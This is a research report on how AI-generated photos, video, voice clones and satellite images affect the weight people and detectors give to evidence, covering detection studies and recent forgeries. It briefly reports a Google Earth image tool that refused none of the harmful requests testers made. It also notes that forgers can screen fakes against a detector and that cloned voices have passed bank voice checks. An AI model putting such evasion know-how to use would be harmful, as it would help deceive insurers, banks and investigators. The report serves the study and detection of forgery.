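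Other researchers gave mock jurors a confession that conflicted with DNA evidence. Most verdicts followed the DNA, but guilty verdicts rose markedly when the prosecution offered a theory to explain why the defendant's DNA was absent, for example that he had not ejaculated. Such a theory lowers g, the chance in the formula that a guilty man would leave a matching trace, so a missing match counts less in his favor. The jurors were right to respond to the theory if it was plausible. But prosecutors can come up with such a theory in most cases, and the experiments do not show whether jurors gave it less weight for that reason.

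### Video against text

Media researchers often explain trust in video by the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat a message as credible if it looks and sounds like the real world. A video of a politician speaking resembles meeting the politician more than a transcript does, so people using this shortcut trust the video more.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared video with text in two experiments on 7,609 Americans, using 72 genuine clips. One experiment used 48 political advertisements and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, a participant watched the clip, read a detailed transcript of it or saw nothing. Those who had watched or read it rated whether the events in it had really happened, for instance whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that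 public college should be free. Everyone then said whether they agreed with the message.

Video raised belief that the event was real by 0.26 standard deviations more than text did in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, so the average viewer was more convinced than about 60% of readers. Agreement with the message rose by only 0.08 and 0.11 in the two experiments, and willingness to share it by 0.08. Across the 72 messages, the largest effect of video on agreement was smaller than its smallest effect on belief.

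This gap is reasonable, because being certain that Sanders made a proposal is not a reason to support it. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Hendrix's *Researchers* (2021) that the findings had left him less worried about deepfakes, but still worried. Video can do harm without changing anyone's political opinions, for example by convincing people that a bombing happened when it didn't.

Rini's idea of an epistemic backstop might also suggest an increase larger than 0.26, since the transcript was only someone's written account of a recording. The increase may have been small because most of the claims were easy to believe anyway. The prior probability that a politician said something typical of their party in an advertisement is high, so by the formula even strong evidence can raise it only a little. The clips did not test the case Rini cares about most, in which a recording contradicts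 a firm denial.

All 72 clips were genuine, whereas an earlier field experiment in and around Delhi and Patna, in India, used only false stories. Researchers showed 180 people a WhatsApp message with a video, audio or text version of a story about rice made from plastic, a supposed terrorist whom villagers had caught, or a politician whose slowed-down speech made him seem drunk. On a 7-point scale, credibility averaged 4.58 for video, 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. City dwellers were no harder to fool than villagers.

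The advantage of video came from people who did not care much about the topic. Those who cared a lot found the audio and text versions more credible than the video. The realism heuristic explained the results only for the less interested group, which makes sense because people who care less are more likely to rely on a shortcut that saves effort. The study had only about 60 people per format and three stories, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

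### When the speech is fake

Experiments that use only genuine clips or only false stories can show whether video makes people more trusting, but not whether it helps them tell real from fabricated. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) mixed real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. They ran five experiments with 2,215 participants and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

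In the first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches, half of them fabricated. They were right 57% of the time with transcripts, 81% with audio and 86% with video with sound. In a later experiment, 1,006 people judged real speeches and improved fakes. Compared with a transcript, video with sound made them about 12 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 27 points more accurate on fabricated ones.

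Under the realism heuristic, video should make both real and fabricated speeches more believable. In this experiment, video made people more likely to believe the real speeches and less likely to believe the fabricated ones, because they could judge the voice and facial movements as well as the words. Viewers therefore gave video some extra trust, but withdrew it when a particular video looked or sounded wrong.

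The questions may have put people on their guard, so Groh and colleagues asked 200 others only what came to mind after each item. These participants voiced suspicion about 32% of fabricated videos, 7% of fabricated transcripts and 6% of real videos. The difference between formats remained, but participants voiced no suspicion about roughly two thirds of the fabricated videos.

Earlier studies disagree. Groh and colleagues describe an experiment with six deepfakes and nine genuine videos that found people equally good at telling truth from fabrication in video, audio and text. Other researchers found that people considered a deepfake of a Dutch politician less credible than the original video, and that it was no more persuasive than the text alone. Groh and colleagues suspect that such studies disagree because each used so few clips. The results of Groh and colleagues match those of Wittenberg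 and colleagues for genuine speeches but differ from those of the Indian experiment for false ones, perhaps because the Indian stories were about events, so viewers had no familiar face and voice to check them against.

This skepticism about fakes depends on visible or audible flaws. When Groh and colleagues replaced a human impersonator's voice with a cloned one, people's accuracy in identifying the fakes fell from 83% to 72%. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that flaws modestly lowered credibility even when the message was true. They filmed an actor giving a seven-minute lesson about viruses, then made versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Among 365 Americans, credibility fell from 6.18 on a 7-point scale for the real recording to 5.64 for the version with both. Viewers learned about as much from each of these two versions.

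The team collected its data in 2023 with that year's tools, so the loss of credibility would probably be smaller with generators from late 2026. In two companion experiments, the researchers added a faint moving duplicate of the picture, and credibility fell again. The duplicate had nothing to do with whether the lesson was accurate, so viewers were reacting to how the recording looked, which is what generators have improved most.

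### Satellite images, logs and documents

*Private Eyes in the Sky* reports surveys in which images from commercial satellites shifted Americans' opinions and, depending on what they showed, either weakened or strengthened the effect of a government's own statements. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, who ran the surveys, have argued elsewhere that such images could push policymakers towards more confrontational policies if they stir up the public. The surveys establish that people give satellite images weight, but experiments have not tested whether a satellite image of a missile site carries more weight than a photograph taken from the ground or a named witness.

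No published experiment, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have compared satellite images, maps, phone records, GPS logs, letterheads or official seals with photographs or testimony as evidence for the same claim. *False Confessions*, a 2025 review of research on confessions, lists the effect of different evidence types on perceived guilt among the questions that still need study.

The common view that people trust these records more than a witness therefore rests on indirect evidence. Mock jurors gave physical evidence about 30 points and an eyewitness about 20. Like a fingerprint, a phone log comes from a physical process and usually needs an expert to explain it. But phone logs lack the fame that fingerprints have gained from a century of police work and crime fiction, so the comparison may overstate the weight people give a log.

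Legal rules are another indirect guide. The federal rule on sealed public documents shows what its drafters thought of seals in 1975, which may differ from what a juror or bank clerk thinks now. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that satellite images often come with better records of their source than videos by private citizens, and proposes that the International Criminal Court should demand a more specific objection before doubting satellite images. The proposal is about how much weight judges should give these images, and nobody has measured how much they actually give them.

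In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask people how likely a claim is, such as that a truck crossed a border on a certain night. They could then show each group a different record, such as a satellite image, a GPS log, a customs form with a seal or a guard's statement, and ask again. The change in odds would measure the weight people give each kind of evidence on the same scale. Researchers could also tell half of each group how easily someone could fake the record, to see whether that affects its weight.

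### Reliability, familiarity and difficulty of forgery

Mock jurors' weighting of evidence follows its reliability only loosely. They rank eyewitnesses below DNA, which is consistent with the scientific evidence, but they put fingerprints and fibers level with DNA. Pearson and colleagues conclude that their participants' views match long-standing beliefs about forensic science better than recent research on it, and suggest that television crime dramas may have reinforced those beliefs. Eyewitness testimony was also once considered highly reliable, but it may have lost some of that reputation after more than 30 years of experiments on mistaken identification, which newspapers and defense lawyers publicized.

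Familiarity explains part of this. It fits the preference for DNA over a shoeprint of the same strength. It does not fit the lower weight people give eyewitnesses, since everyone is familiar with people describing what they saw. If people do place unusual trust in satellite images, familiarity would not explain that either, since most respondents in a survey of 99 Americans did not know that commercial satellites existed.

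The evidence that people respond to how hard something is to forge is weaker still. The best support is that Thompson and Newman's model for DNA evidence worked when it used people's own estimates of the chance of a frame-up. The video results also fit this idea, because false videos used to be much harder to make than false transcripts. But the realism heuristic predicts the same results, and the Indian participants' own explanations favor the heuristic. More than 70% of people in each group cited earlier experience, such as similar stories they had heard. Among those who saw the video, 26% also said that it seemed real, compared with 10% for audio and 15% for text.

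These experiments suggest that people mostly judge a kind of evidence by its reputation, then adjust for how convincing the particular item seems. Both habits make them easier to fool when forgery becomes easy. A reputation can take decades to change, as that of eyewitness testimony seems to have done, while image generators went from making obviously flawed images to convincing ones within a few years. People would become more cautious about a kind of evidence only if they heard that it had become easier to forge, or noticed something wrong with the item in front of them.

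## Photographs, video and voice recordings

AI made photographs, video and voice recordings easy to forge convincingly before any other kind of evidence. Developers could train generators on the huge numbers of pictures, clips and recordings already online, and forgers can check their own work by looking or listening. Experiments from the past year or so have measured how often other people can tell the forgeries from genuine examples.

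### Lay people and damaged goods

The most useful measurement for photographs comes from *Can You Trust What You See?*, which tested people on the kind of picture that turns up in consumer complaints, insurance claims and product liability cases. The researchers collected 200 real photographs, 20 in each of ten categories, and left out any that looked professionally lit. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, described each photograph, including any flaws, and six image generators each made one picture from every description. The full set, called SLED-1400, contains the 200 real photographs and 1,200 fakes. The researchers used every fake, whereas a forger would choose the best ones, so fakes in real disputes may be better.

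The 136 participants were adults with no forensic training. Each judged 20 images, half of them real. They knew that some were AI-generated, and they could not zoom in. They answered "unsure" 5% of the time. When they gave a definite answer, they were right 64.8% of the time, judging 64.2% of the real photographs and 34.6% of the fakes to be real.

Lay people are therefore about 1.9 times (0.642/0.346) as likely to call a real photograph real as they are to call a fake one real. Suppose an insurance clerk knows that three in four of the damage photographs she receives are genuine. If one looks real to her, the chance that it is genuine rises from 75% to 85%, and if it looks fake, the chance falls only to 62%. If she turned down every claim with a suspicious-looking photograph, she would reject more honest customers than cheats. A lay judgment of "real" also restores very little of the weight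 that the editor's photograph of the warehouse fire lost when forgery became common.

Results depended heavily on the generator. The table shows the share of each generator's pictures that people recognized as fake, and the average share that four AI models recognized when judging the same images.

| Generator | People | AI models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 97.6% |
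| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Google) | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | 48.5% | 5.9% |

According to the paper, the human results for Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. That slightly understates the participants' ability, since they called 48.5% of the fakes from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image fake, but only 35.8% of real photographs. Still, if Gemini-3-Pro-Image is the suspected source, a verdict of "real" multiplies the odds that a photograph is real by only about 1.25. All six generators date from early 2026 or before, and their makers have since released newer ones.

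### Why people rejected real receipts

The mistakes also varied with what the photograph showed.

| Category | Real photographs rejected | Fakes accepted | Effect of a "real" verdict on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 51.3% | 29.1% | × 1.7 |
| Environmental damage | 38.6% | 27.6% | × 2.2 |
| Car damage | 38.0% | 27.8% | × 2.2 |
| Food spoilage | 37.0% | 39.0% | × 1.6 |
| Plant damage | 35.7% | 37.4% | × 1.7 |
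| Clothing defects | 32.5% | 38.3% | × 1.8 |
| Electronics damage | 31.2% | 43.1% | × 1.6 |
| Delivery scenes | 29.3% | 36.9% | × 1.9 |
| Household damage | 28.6% | 37.2% | × 1.9 |
| Product defects | 27.5% | 35.1% | × 2.1 |

Some of these figures rest on small samples, such as 28 judgments of real household damage. Still, the last column varies little, so people were about equally poor judges of every category. They leaned towards suspicion with receipts and towards trust with broken electronics.

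Participants who rejected real receipts pointed to creases that did not join up, warped paper and misaligned text. But thermal paper does crease and warp, and cheap printers misalign text. Advising people to look harder for flaws would probably lead to more of these mistakes, since these participants had found flaws and wrongly taken them as signs of forgery. Participants wrote 98% of their reasons in Chinese, so if many of the receipts came from other countries, unfamiliar layouts may also have made them suspicious.

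Taking longer did not help either. Accuracy was 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes, presumably because people spent longer on the hard images. People's confidence predicted their accuracy better. They were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7 and 82% of the time when they rated it 7.

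Older results are similar. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) reports an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. Expertise helps somewhat. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, radiologists who knew that some X-rays were synthetic told them from real ones with 75% accuracy. Before they knew, only 41% had remarked that the images looked AI-generated. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model.

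### AI models as judges of photographs

The four AI models in the SLED-1400 test were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, all general-purpose systems from around late 2025. None of them labeled any real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 44% of the fakes.

This makes a verdict of "fake" much stronger evidence than a verdict of "real". A model that makes no mistakes on 200 real photographs could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. Even at that rate, a verdict of "fake" from the average model multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by about 29. A verdict of "real" multiplies the odds that it is real by 1.8, and by only 1.06 if the suspected source is Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A lawyer who shows that a chatbot found nothing wrong with a photograph has therefore given very little evidence that it is real.

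The models could tell real and fake images apart better than their verdicts alone showed. When the researchers used each verdict and the model's stated confidence to rank images by suspicion, Gemini 3 Flash put a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. It could have caught more fakes by accepting a few false alarms. But the stated confidence, which users see, was misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 and 29% of the time at level 7.

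Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because all four missed the same 38.8% of fakes. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been about 10%. People made different mistakes, partly because they used everyday knowledge. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models accepted it with high confidence, but a participant objected that nobody would serve burnt food that way. On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most models were wrong, and on 10.4% the reverse was true. On another 15.2%, most people and most models were both wrong, so combining the two majority votes could not have given the right answer.

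### Video

People are no better at telling real from AI-generated video than they are with photographs, at least when the sound is off, even though video also lets them check whether objects and people move correctly. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, such as cooking or melting glaciers. Half were real and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, which were current generators when the team collected its data in November 2025. Viewers were right 62.5% of the time and showed no bias towards either answer, so a verdict of "real" multiplies the odds that a clip is real by about 1.7.

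Participants expected beforehand to get 62% right on average, which was accurate for the group, although many individuals were far off. Participants also overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident about individual clips were more inclined to call clips real and more willing to share them.

How well people recognize a fake video depends heavily on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 people to judge whether 36 silent clips were real. Viewers recognized as fake 79% of the clips in which a model had animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a typed description. They accepted 64% of the real clips as real, so their verdict of "real" multiplies the odds that a clip is real rather than a Veo 3 fake by only 1.1. When a model had extended real footage beyond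 the edges of its frame, they recognized 49% of the clips as altered, and only 32% when the footage was historical. This fits the earlier point that the genuine part of an altered item makes the whole item more credible. With only six clips per technique, one unusually good or bad clip could have shifted these percentages a lot.

In the paper, viewers called about 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips AI-generated, which is less than half of all clips. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that they were biased towards suspecting AI.

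Wegmann and colleagues tested fakes made with older tools, from 2023. They asked viewers of the virus lesson whether someone had digitally altered the video. Of those who saw the version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said yes, compared with 14% of those who saw the untouched recording. A "yes" therefore multiplied the odds of alteration by nearly 4. Fewer viewers said yes when only the face (42%) or only the voice (32%) was synthetic. Another 39% of those who saw the real recording did not know. Viewers in the later studies did worse, probably because generators had improved, but those studies also used short, silent clips, while the lesson lasted seven minutes and had sound.

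Groh and colleagues' experiments with political speeches suggest that sound helps people catch fakes, so the results for silent clips may underestimate how well people spot fake videos of someone talking. Those results are a fair guide to footage without speech, such as video of a street or a fire.

### Voice

The largest study of fake voices suggests that people have become worse at recognizing real ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from real speakers and from 138 systems that generate or convert speech. It compares the results with those of an almost identical game from 2021, which used 13 systems.

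| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake voices recognized as fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real voices recognized as real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Effect of a "real" verdict on the odds | × 2.7 | × 2.2 |

The overall detection rate for fakes was stable, but listeners caught only 61.3% of the clips from commercial services, compared with 75% to 77% of those from some older or simpler designs. When the alternative is a commercial clone, a verdict of "real" multiplies the odds that a clip is real by about 1.7. The game also showed easily recognized systems less often, so its averages don't represent a random sample of fakes. Some of the real recordings used in 2026 came from collections that did not exist in 2021, which may explain part of the fall in recognition of real voices. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells voice cloning.

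*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, tested voices in scam calls. Human actors and a speech generator read the same scripts, including every "um" and "uh", and listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. The study had 22 listeners, 16 clips and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those particular voices more than scam calls in general. Still, many listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a human, and a forger can type those into the script.

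Forged testimony or a forged phone call usually has to sound like a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench* (2026), a newer test with 1,290 listeners, the average same-speaker judgment on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.59 for a clone of the speaker and 0.27 for a clone of somebody else. People can also miss a clone of someone they know. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews older work in which people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognized it as a clone only 37% of the time. The lowest rate in that review, 16%, was for recordings that mixed genuine and cloned speech.

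### Voices as passwords

Some banks use a customer's voice to confirm who is calling. As KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* explains, software looks for the distinctive patterns in a short sample of speech. Banks adopted this method partly because thieves had obtained so many Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers.

Voice cloning imitates the same patterns. In 2023 the Vice reporter Joseph Cox uploaded five minutes of his speech to a free ElevenLabs service and used the clone to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 that AI had "defeated" voice checks, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* reports. Even so, *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026) describes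 them as still widely used in finance and public services.

One reporter's success and one executive's remark are not enough to show how often cloned voices pass the check, and the check's value as evidence depends on that rate. Suppose a system accepts 95% of genuine customers and 1% of impostors who use their own voices. A pass then multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 95. If impostors switch to clones that pass half the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.9, even though genuine customers notice no change.

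Fraudsters can also deceive people instead of software. In February 2026 they took about €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026) reports that they combined a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, with a clone of a well-known business lawyer's voice. *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Fideuram's chairman believed the request and told his finance department to arrange transfers abroad, and that some €36 million was still missing in September. The voice did not corroborate the message, since the same fraudsters produced both.

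### Why detectors weaken

Software that detects fakes usually learns from labeled examples of real and generated files. It tends to learn the features that most easily separate the two groups, and these are often by-products of one generator's design, such as a faint regular pattern in the fine detail of every picture that generator makes. A generator with a different design leaves different traces, which the detector wasn't trained to detect, so it classifies the file as real. An aging detector's errors are therefore mostly missed fakes, with few false alarms.

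The researchers tried three specialized detectors, published in 2020, 2022 and 2023, on the same SLED-1400 images. All three accepted at least 97.5% of the real photographs, but they caught 1.2%, 9.2% and none of the fakes, respectively, far fewer than the general-purpose models or the lay participants did.

Voice detectors have held up better. The detector Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the 2021 detector. It scored above 99% on four of the ten families of voice systems but only about 84% on two of the newer ones, including the type most common among freely downloadable voice models. Its training data was partly public, and most of the fakes in the game also came from public collections, so it may do worse on systems it wasn't trained on.

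Developers can keep retraining detectors as new generators come out. *Can You Trust What You See?* describes an experiment that did this. The updates made the detector better at catching output from generators that did not exist yet, except when a new generator had a very different architecture. Another approach is to train a detector only on real photographs and have it flag anything that deviates from them. This requires no AI-generated examples, but generators learn to imitate real photographs, so the deviations should shrink as the imitations improve.

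A forger can also use a detector to choose which fake to send. If the detector catches 90% of a generator's pictures, about one in ten gets through, and ten pictures now cost very little to make. The forger needs access to the same detector the recipient uses, so a bank or insurer that keeps its detector private has an advantage over one that relies on a public website.

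## Satellite images

An analyst can often check a satellite image of a damaged air base against other cameras' pictures of the same base from a week earlier or a day later, whereas an insurance clerk with a photograph of a dented car usually has nothing to compare it with. AI makes it easy to fake an image but can't put the fake into an operator's archive, so most of the trust that satellite images still deserve comes from those archives.

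### Why they were hard to fake

Imaging satellites cost a lot to build and launch, and some governments regulate what their operators may sell. High-resolution images therefore come mainly from a few companies, such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence). *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide from the mapping platform Soar Atlas, advises caution about any high-resolution image that credits no source.

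Orbital data for most commercial satellites are also public, so anyone can work out when one could have photographed a given place. Many satellites pass over each place at about the same time of day. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, for example, pass at around 10:30 a.m. local solar time, roughly every five days. Operators store their images with the date and time, and several operators photograph the same places. A forger therefore had to make an image that matched images other people held.

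The overhead view also used to make satellite images harder to forge. Before mapping services put the whole planet online, few people had a picture of a foreign air base from above to copy. Forgers can now get one free, and the unfamiliar view mostly helps them, because most viewers still don't know what an oil fire should look like from orbit. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that if someone changes a small detail in a satellite image, "most likely nobody will notice".

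### How an analyst checks one

An analyst checking a satellite image posted online would first identify the company that took it, then search that company's catalog by place and date. A generated image won't appear there, even if it carries the company's logo. During the Iran war, an X account used stolen logos to pose as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyzes satellite images, and posted watermarked pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese services Weibo and WeChat, and had warned of impostors in February.

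The analyst can then check whether that company's satellite passed over the depot that morning, and whether thick cloud would have blocked its view. This catches only careless forgers, because a careful one can look up a real pass and quote it. The analyst can't make these checks if the screenshot gives no time.

Too much detail is another sign of a fake. The best commercial images have pixels about 30 centimeters across, so a car is about 15 pixels long and its side mirrors are too small to see. A forger can remove the excess detail by shrinking the picture.

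Shadows offer a more exact test. A shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, which depends on the place, date and time. The Tehran Times picture of the base in Bahrain, which circulated after February 28, 2026, was made from a Google Earth image dated February 10, 2025. At 10:30 solar time, a 20-meter building in Bahrain casts a shadow of about 21 meters on February 10 and about 17 meters on February 28, a difference of about seven pixels in an image with half-meter pixels. An altered copy usually keeps the original shadows, so this test can expose it, unless the forger started from an image taken at the same time of day in the same week of an earlier year.

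Comparing a picture with archived images works best against invented scenes. If the picture shows a road that no earlier image contains, somebody has to explain when it was built. The comparison works less well against an edited copy of a real image, because almost everything in the copy matches. The analyst then has to look for details that should have changed but did not. For example, the Tehran Times picture showed cars at a working base in the same places as a year earlier.

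The hardest check for a forger to pass is an image from another satellite. When militants attacked Niamey airport in Niger, pictures circulated that supposedly showed the civilian terminal on fire. Vantor's own image showed they were fake, as Chopra reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. Radar satellites can also provide this check, even at night and through cloud, because they send out their own pulses and record the echoes. A collapsed building reflects the pulses differently from a standing one. A forger can generate something that looks like a radar image, but cannot insert it into the public archive of the European radar satellites.

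All of these checks except the one against another satellite's archive depend partly on the forger being careless. Forgery is therefore probably still very rare among images that analysts download from an operator.

### From Tacoma to the Gulf

Researchers warned about this years before the tools were good. GIJN's *Deepfake Geography* describes a 2021 study of "location spoofing" by Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues. They trained a model on pairs of street maps and satellite images from one city, then gave it a map of another. Given a map of a neighborhood in Tacoma, Washington, the model drew the real street layout in the style of either Seattle, with low buildings and greenery, or Beijing, with tall buildings and dark shadows. The team found that the fake images differed from real ones in color and fine detail, and called for a system of geographic fact-checking. Such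 a picture misrepresents a place but doesn't show a particular event, so it would have been of limited use as forged evidence.

By 2024, researchers could generate satellite images of a specific site. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) made six versions of a single image of the Neckarwestheim nuclear power plant in Germany by zooming and rotating it. They used these to adapt Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, which could then generate images of the plant in other seasons, in other landscapes and at other times of day.

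One study tested how convincing three methods of faking ordinary aerial scenes, such as housing and farmland, were. Four people judged 836 images and called 75% of the real ones real, compared with 57%, 55% and 33% of the fakes from the three methods. Against the most convincing method, a verdict of "real" multiplied the odds that an image was real by only 1.3. Four judges are too few to say much about people in general, and the real images in this test were small, which makes flaws harder to see.

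In a follow-up that September, *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024), Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues tested a method that gives a forger more control. They built three fictional nuclear plants in a game engine, rendered each from several angles, and had the generator turn the renderings into satellite images. They collected more than 30,000 human ratings, some of them on whether four images showed the same facility, and concluded that authentic-looking images were feasible even though only about 400 such plants exist worldwide. A forger using this method could present matching images as several satellite passes over one site. The standard automatic scores for image quality tended to be higher for pictures that people rated as less realistic, so they are a poor guide to which fakes will deceive people.

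Fakes were already circulating in real conflicts by then, though most were cruder than these. In 2014, Russian state television broadcast a fake satellite image of a fighter jet firing at the Malaysian airliner. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the imagery analyst Damien Symon compared a picture of damage at India's Adampur air base with recent images and found that someone had doctored it (Strick, 2026, *OSINT Field Notes #13*).

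Fake satellite images came faster in the Iran war. DW examined a picture of burning oil fields in Qatar that still had Google Gemini's visible watermark in one corner. A black-and-white picture from the fake MizarVision account showed the Ras Laffan refinery with several smoke plumes at almost the same stage, because the forger had copied one plume repeatedly. The analyst Tal Hagin flagged an image, printed with meaningless coordinates, that appeared to show American and Israeli jets bombing the painted outline of an aircraft.

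These mistakes were basic, but they may not be typical, since good alterations tend to escape fact-checkers. The fakes also tended to be close to the truth. Iranian missiles had hit Qatar's gas facilities, and the Bahrain base was damaged. A reader who knew that would have had less reason to doubt the pictures.

### One click in Google Earth

On July 30, 2026, Google added an experimental feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in to any place, click "create image" and type what they wanted to see there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports that an image model called Nano Banana 2 generated the images and that a "refine" button let users improve the result.

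Google said that it blocked harmful topics and that its other products could recognize each picture by its SynthID watermark. Henk van Ess, a researcher who works with public sources, asked for pictures of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, and told NPR that the tool refused nothing. NPR's own reporters made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of floodwater around the US Capitol. The Federation's author put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Google withdrew the feature on July 31, saying it would work on stronger guardrails.

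Forgers did not need the feature. Whoever made the Bahrain picture five months earlier had combined a Google Earth image with a Google image generator, and anyone can still do that with a screenshot. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that the feature streamlined the process and would lead to more fakes. With the feature withdrawn, the forgery rate for social media screenshots is therefore probably about what it was in the spring.

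The more unusual danger was to Google Earth's archive, which investigators use to check other pictures. Van Ess objected that the fake was now "made inside the thing people use" for checking. Google had not altered the stored images, so an investigator who opened the site still saw real ones. But a screenshot of a fake looked like Google Earth and matched the real archive everywhere except in the part the user had asked to change.

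### What detection software can do

Developers have also built software to detect AI-generated overhead images. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compared two kinds of neural network on about 138,000 real and fake images. A vision transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other, classified 95.11% of the test images correctly. A convolutional network, which concentrates on local texture, classified 87.02% correctly and sometimes labeled real images of deserts and cloudy seas as fake because they had so little structure.

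Those figures are weak evidence about the fakes of 2026. The test images came from the same two collections as the training images, and the fakes among them came mainly from StyleGAN2 and CycleGAN, which are older than today's diffusion models. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) calls these two collections outdated and reports blur, warped shapes and website logos in older sets of fake satellite images.

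In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured how much accuracy detectors lose on better fakes. They assembled 18,410 images from six sources of real imagery, eight recent generators and several kinds of editing. They trained five detectors on part of this set and tested them on images from familiar sources, then on fakes from unfamiliar generators, and finally on images where both the generators and the sources of the real pictures were unfamiliar.

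| Detector | Familiar images | New generators | New generators and new real sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The team also trained the five detectors on the larger of Yerzhanuly's two collections. The detectors scored 70% to 100% on test images from that collection but 54% to 77% on the new set, where guessing would give 50%.

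Aging detectors for photographs mostly miss fakes and raise few false alarms. Satellite detectors can both miss fakes and raise many false alarms, because real satellite images vary with the camera and processing method. In a test where the real images came from unfamiliar sources, Co-Spy labeled 46% of them fake. DINOv3-sup, the most accurate detector in that test, labeled 7% of the real images fake and caught 72% of the fakes. A "fake" result from DINOv3-sup therefore multiplies the odds of forgery by about 10, and a "real" result multiplies the odds that an image is real by about 3.3. If one in ten images that reach a newsroom is fake, a "fake" result from this detector would be right only about 53% of the time.

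Finding the altered part of a real image is harder still. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 1 on how well the pixels it flagged matched the pixels that had been changed. One program scored 0.95 on the older collection it had trained on and 0.27 on the new one. After training on the new collection, it reached 0.80. It still struggled when the forger had copied an object from elsewhere in the same picture or when the generator had redrawn the entire picture. The Bahrain fake was probably redrawn this way, since details changed in places unrelated to the supposed strike.

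None of the eight generators was Google's, although people made several of the war's best-known fakes with Google's tools. Detection software is therefore a weak substitute for an image from a second satellite, and analysts need it most when they have no second image, as was often the case in 2026.

### Operators withhold images

In March 2026, Planet Labs began to delay its images of the Middle East, first by 96 hours and then by 14 days, according to Dutch Caribbean News. On April 4 it told customers by email that it would withhold the images indefinitely. The Jerusalem Post quotes the company's statement that the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". The email, which The Wire (2026) also quotes, called the new arrangement a "managed access model" and applied it to images dating back to March 9.

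Planet would still release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* reports that other providers applied their own controls but that the government had not contacted them. This is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement. Vantor also restricted images, citing its internal policies.

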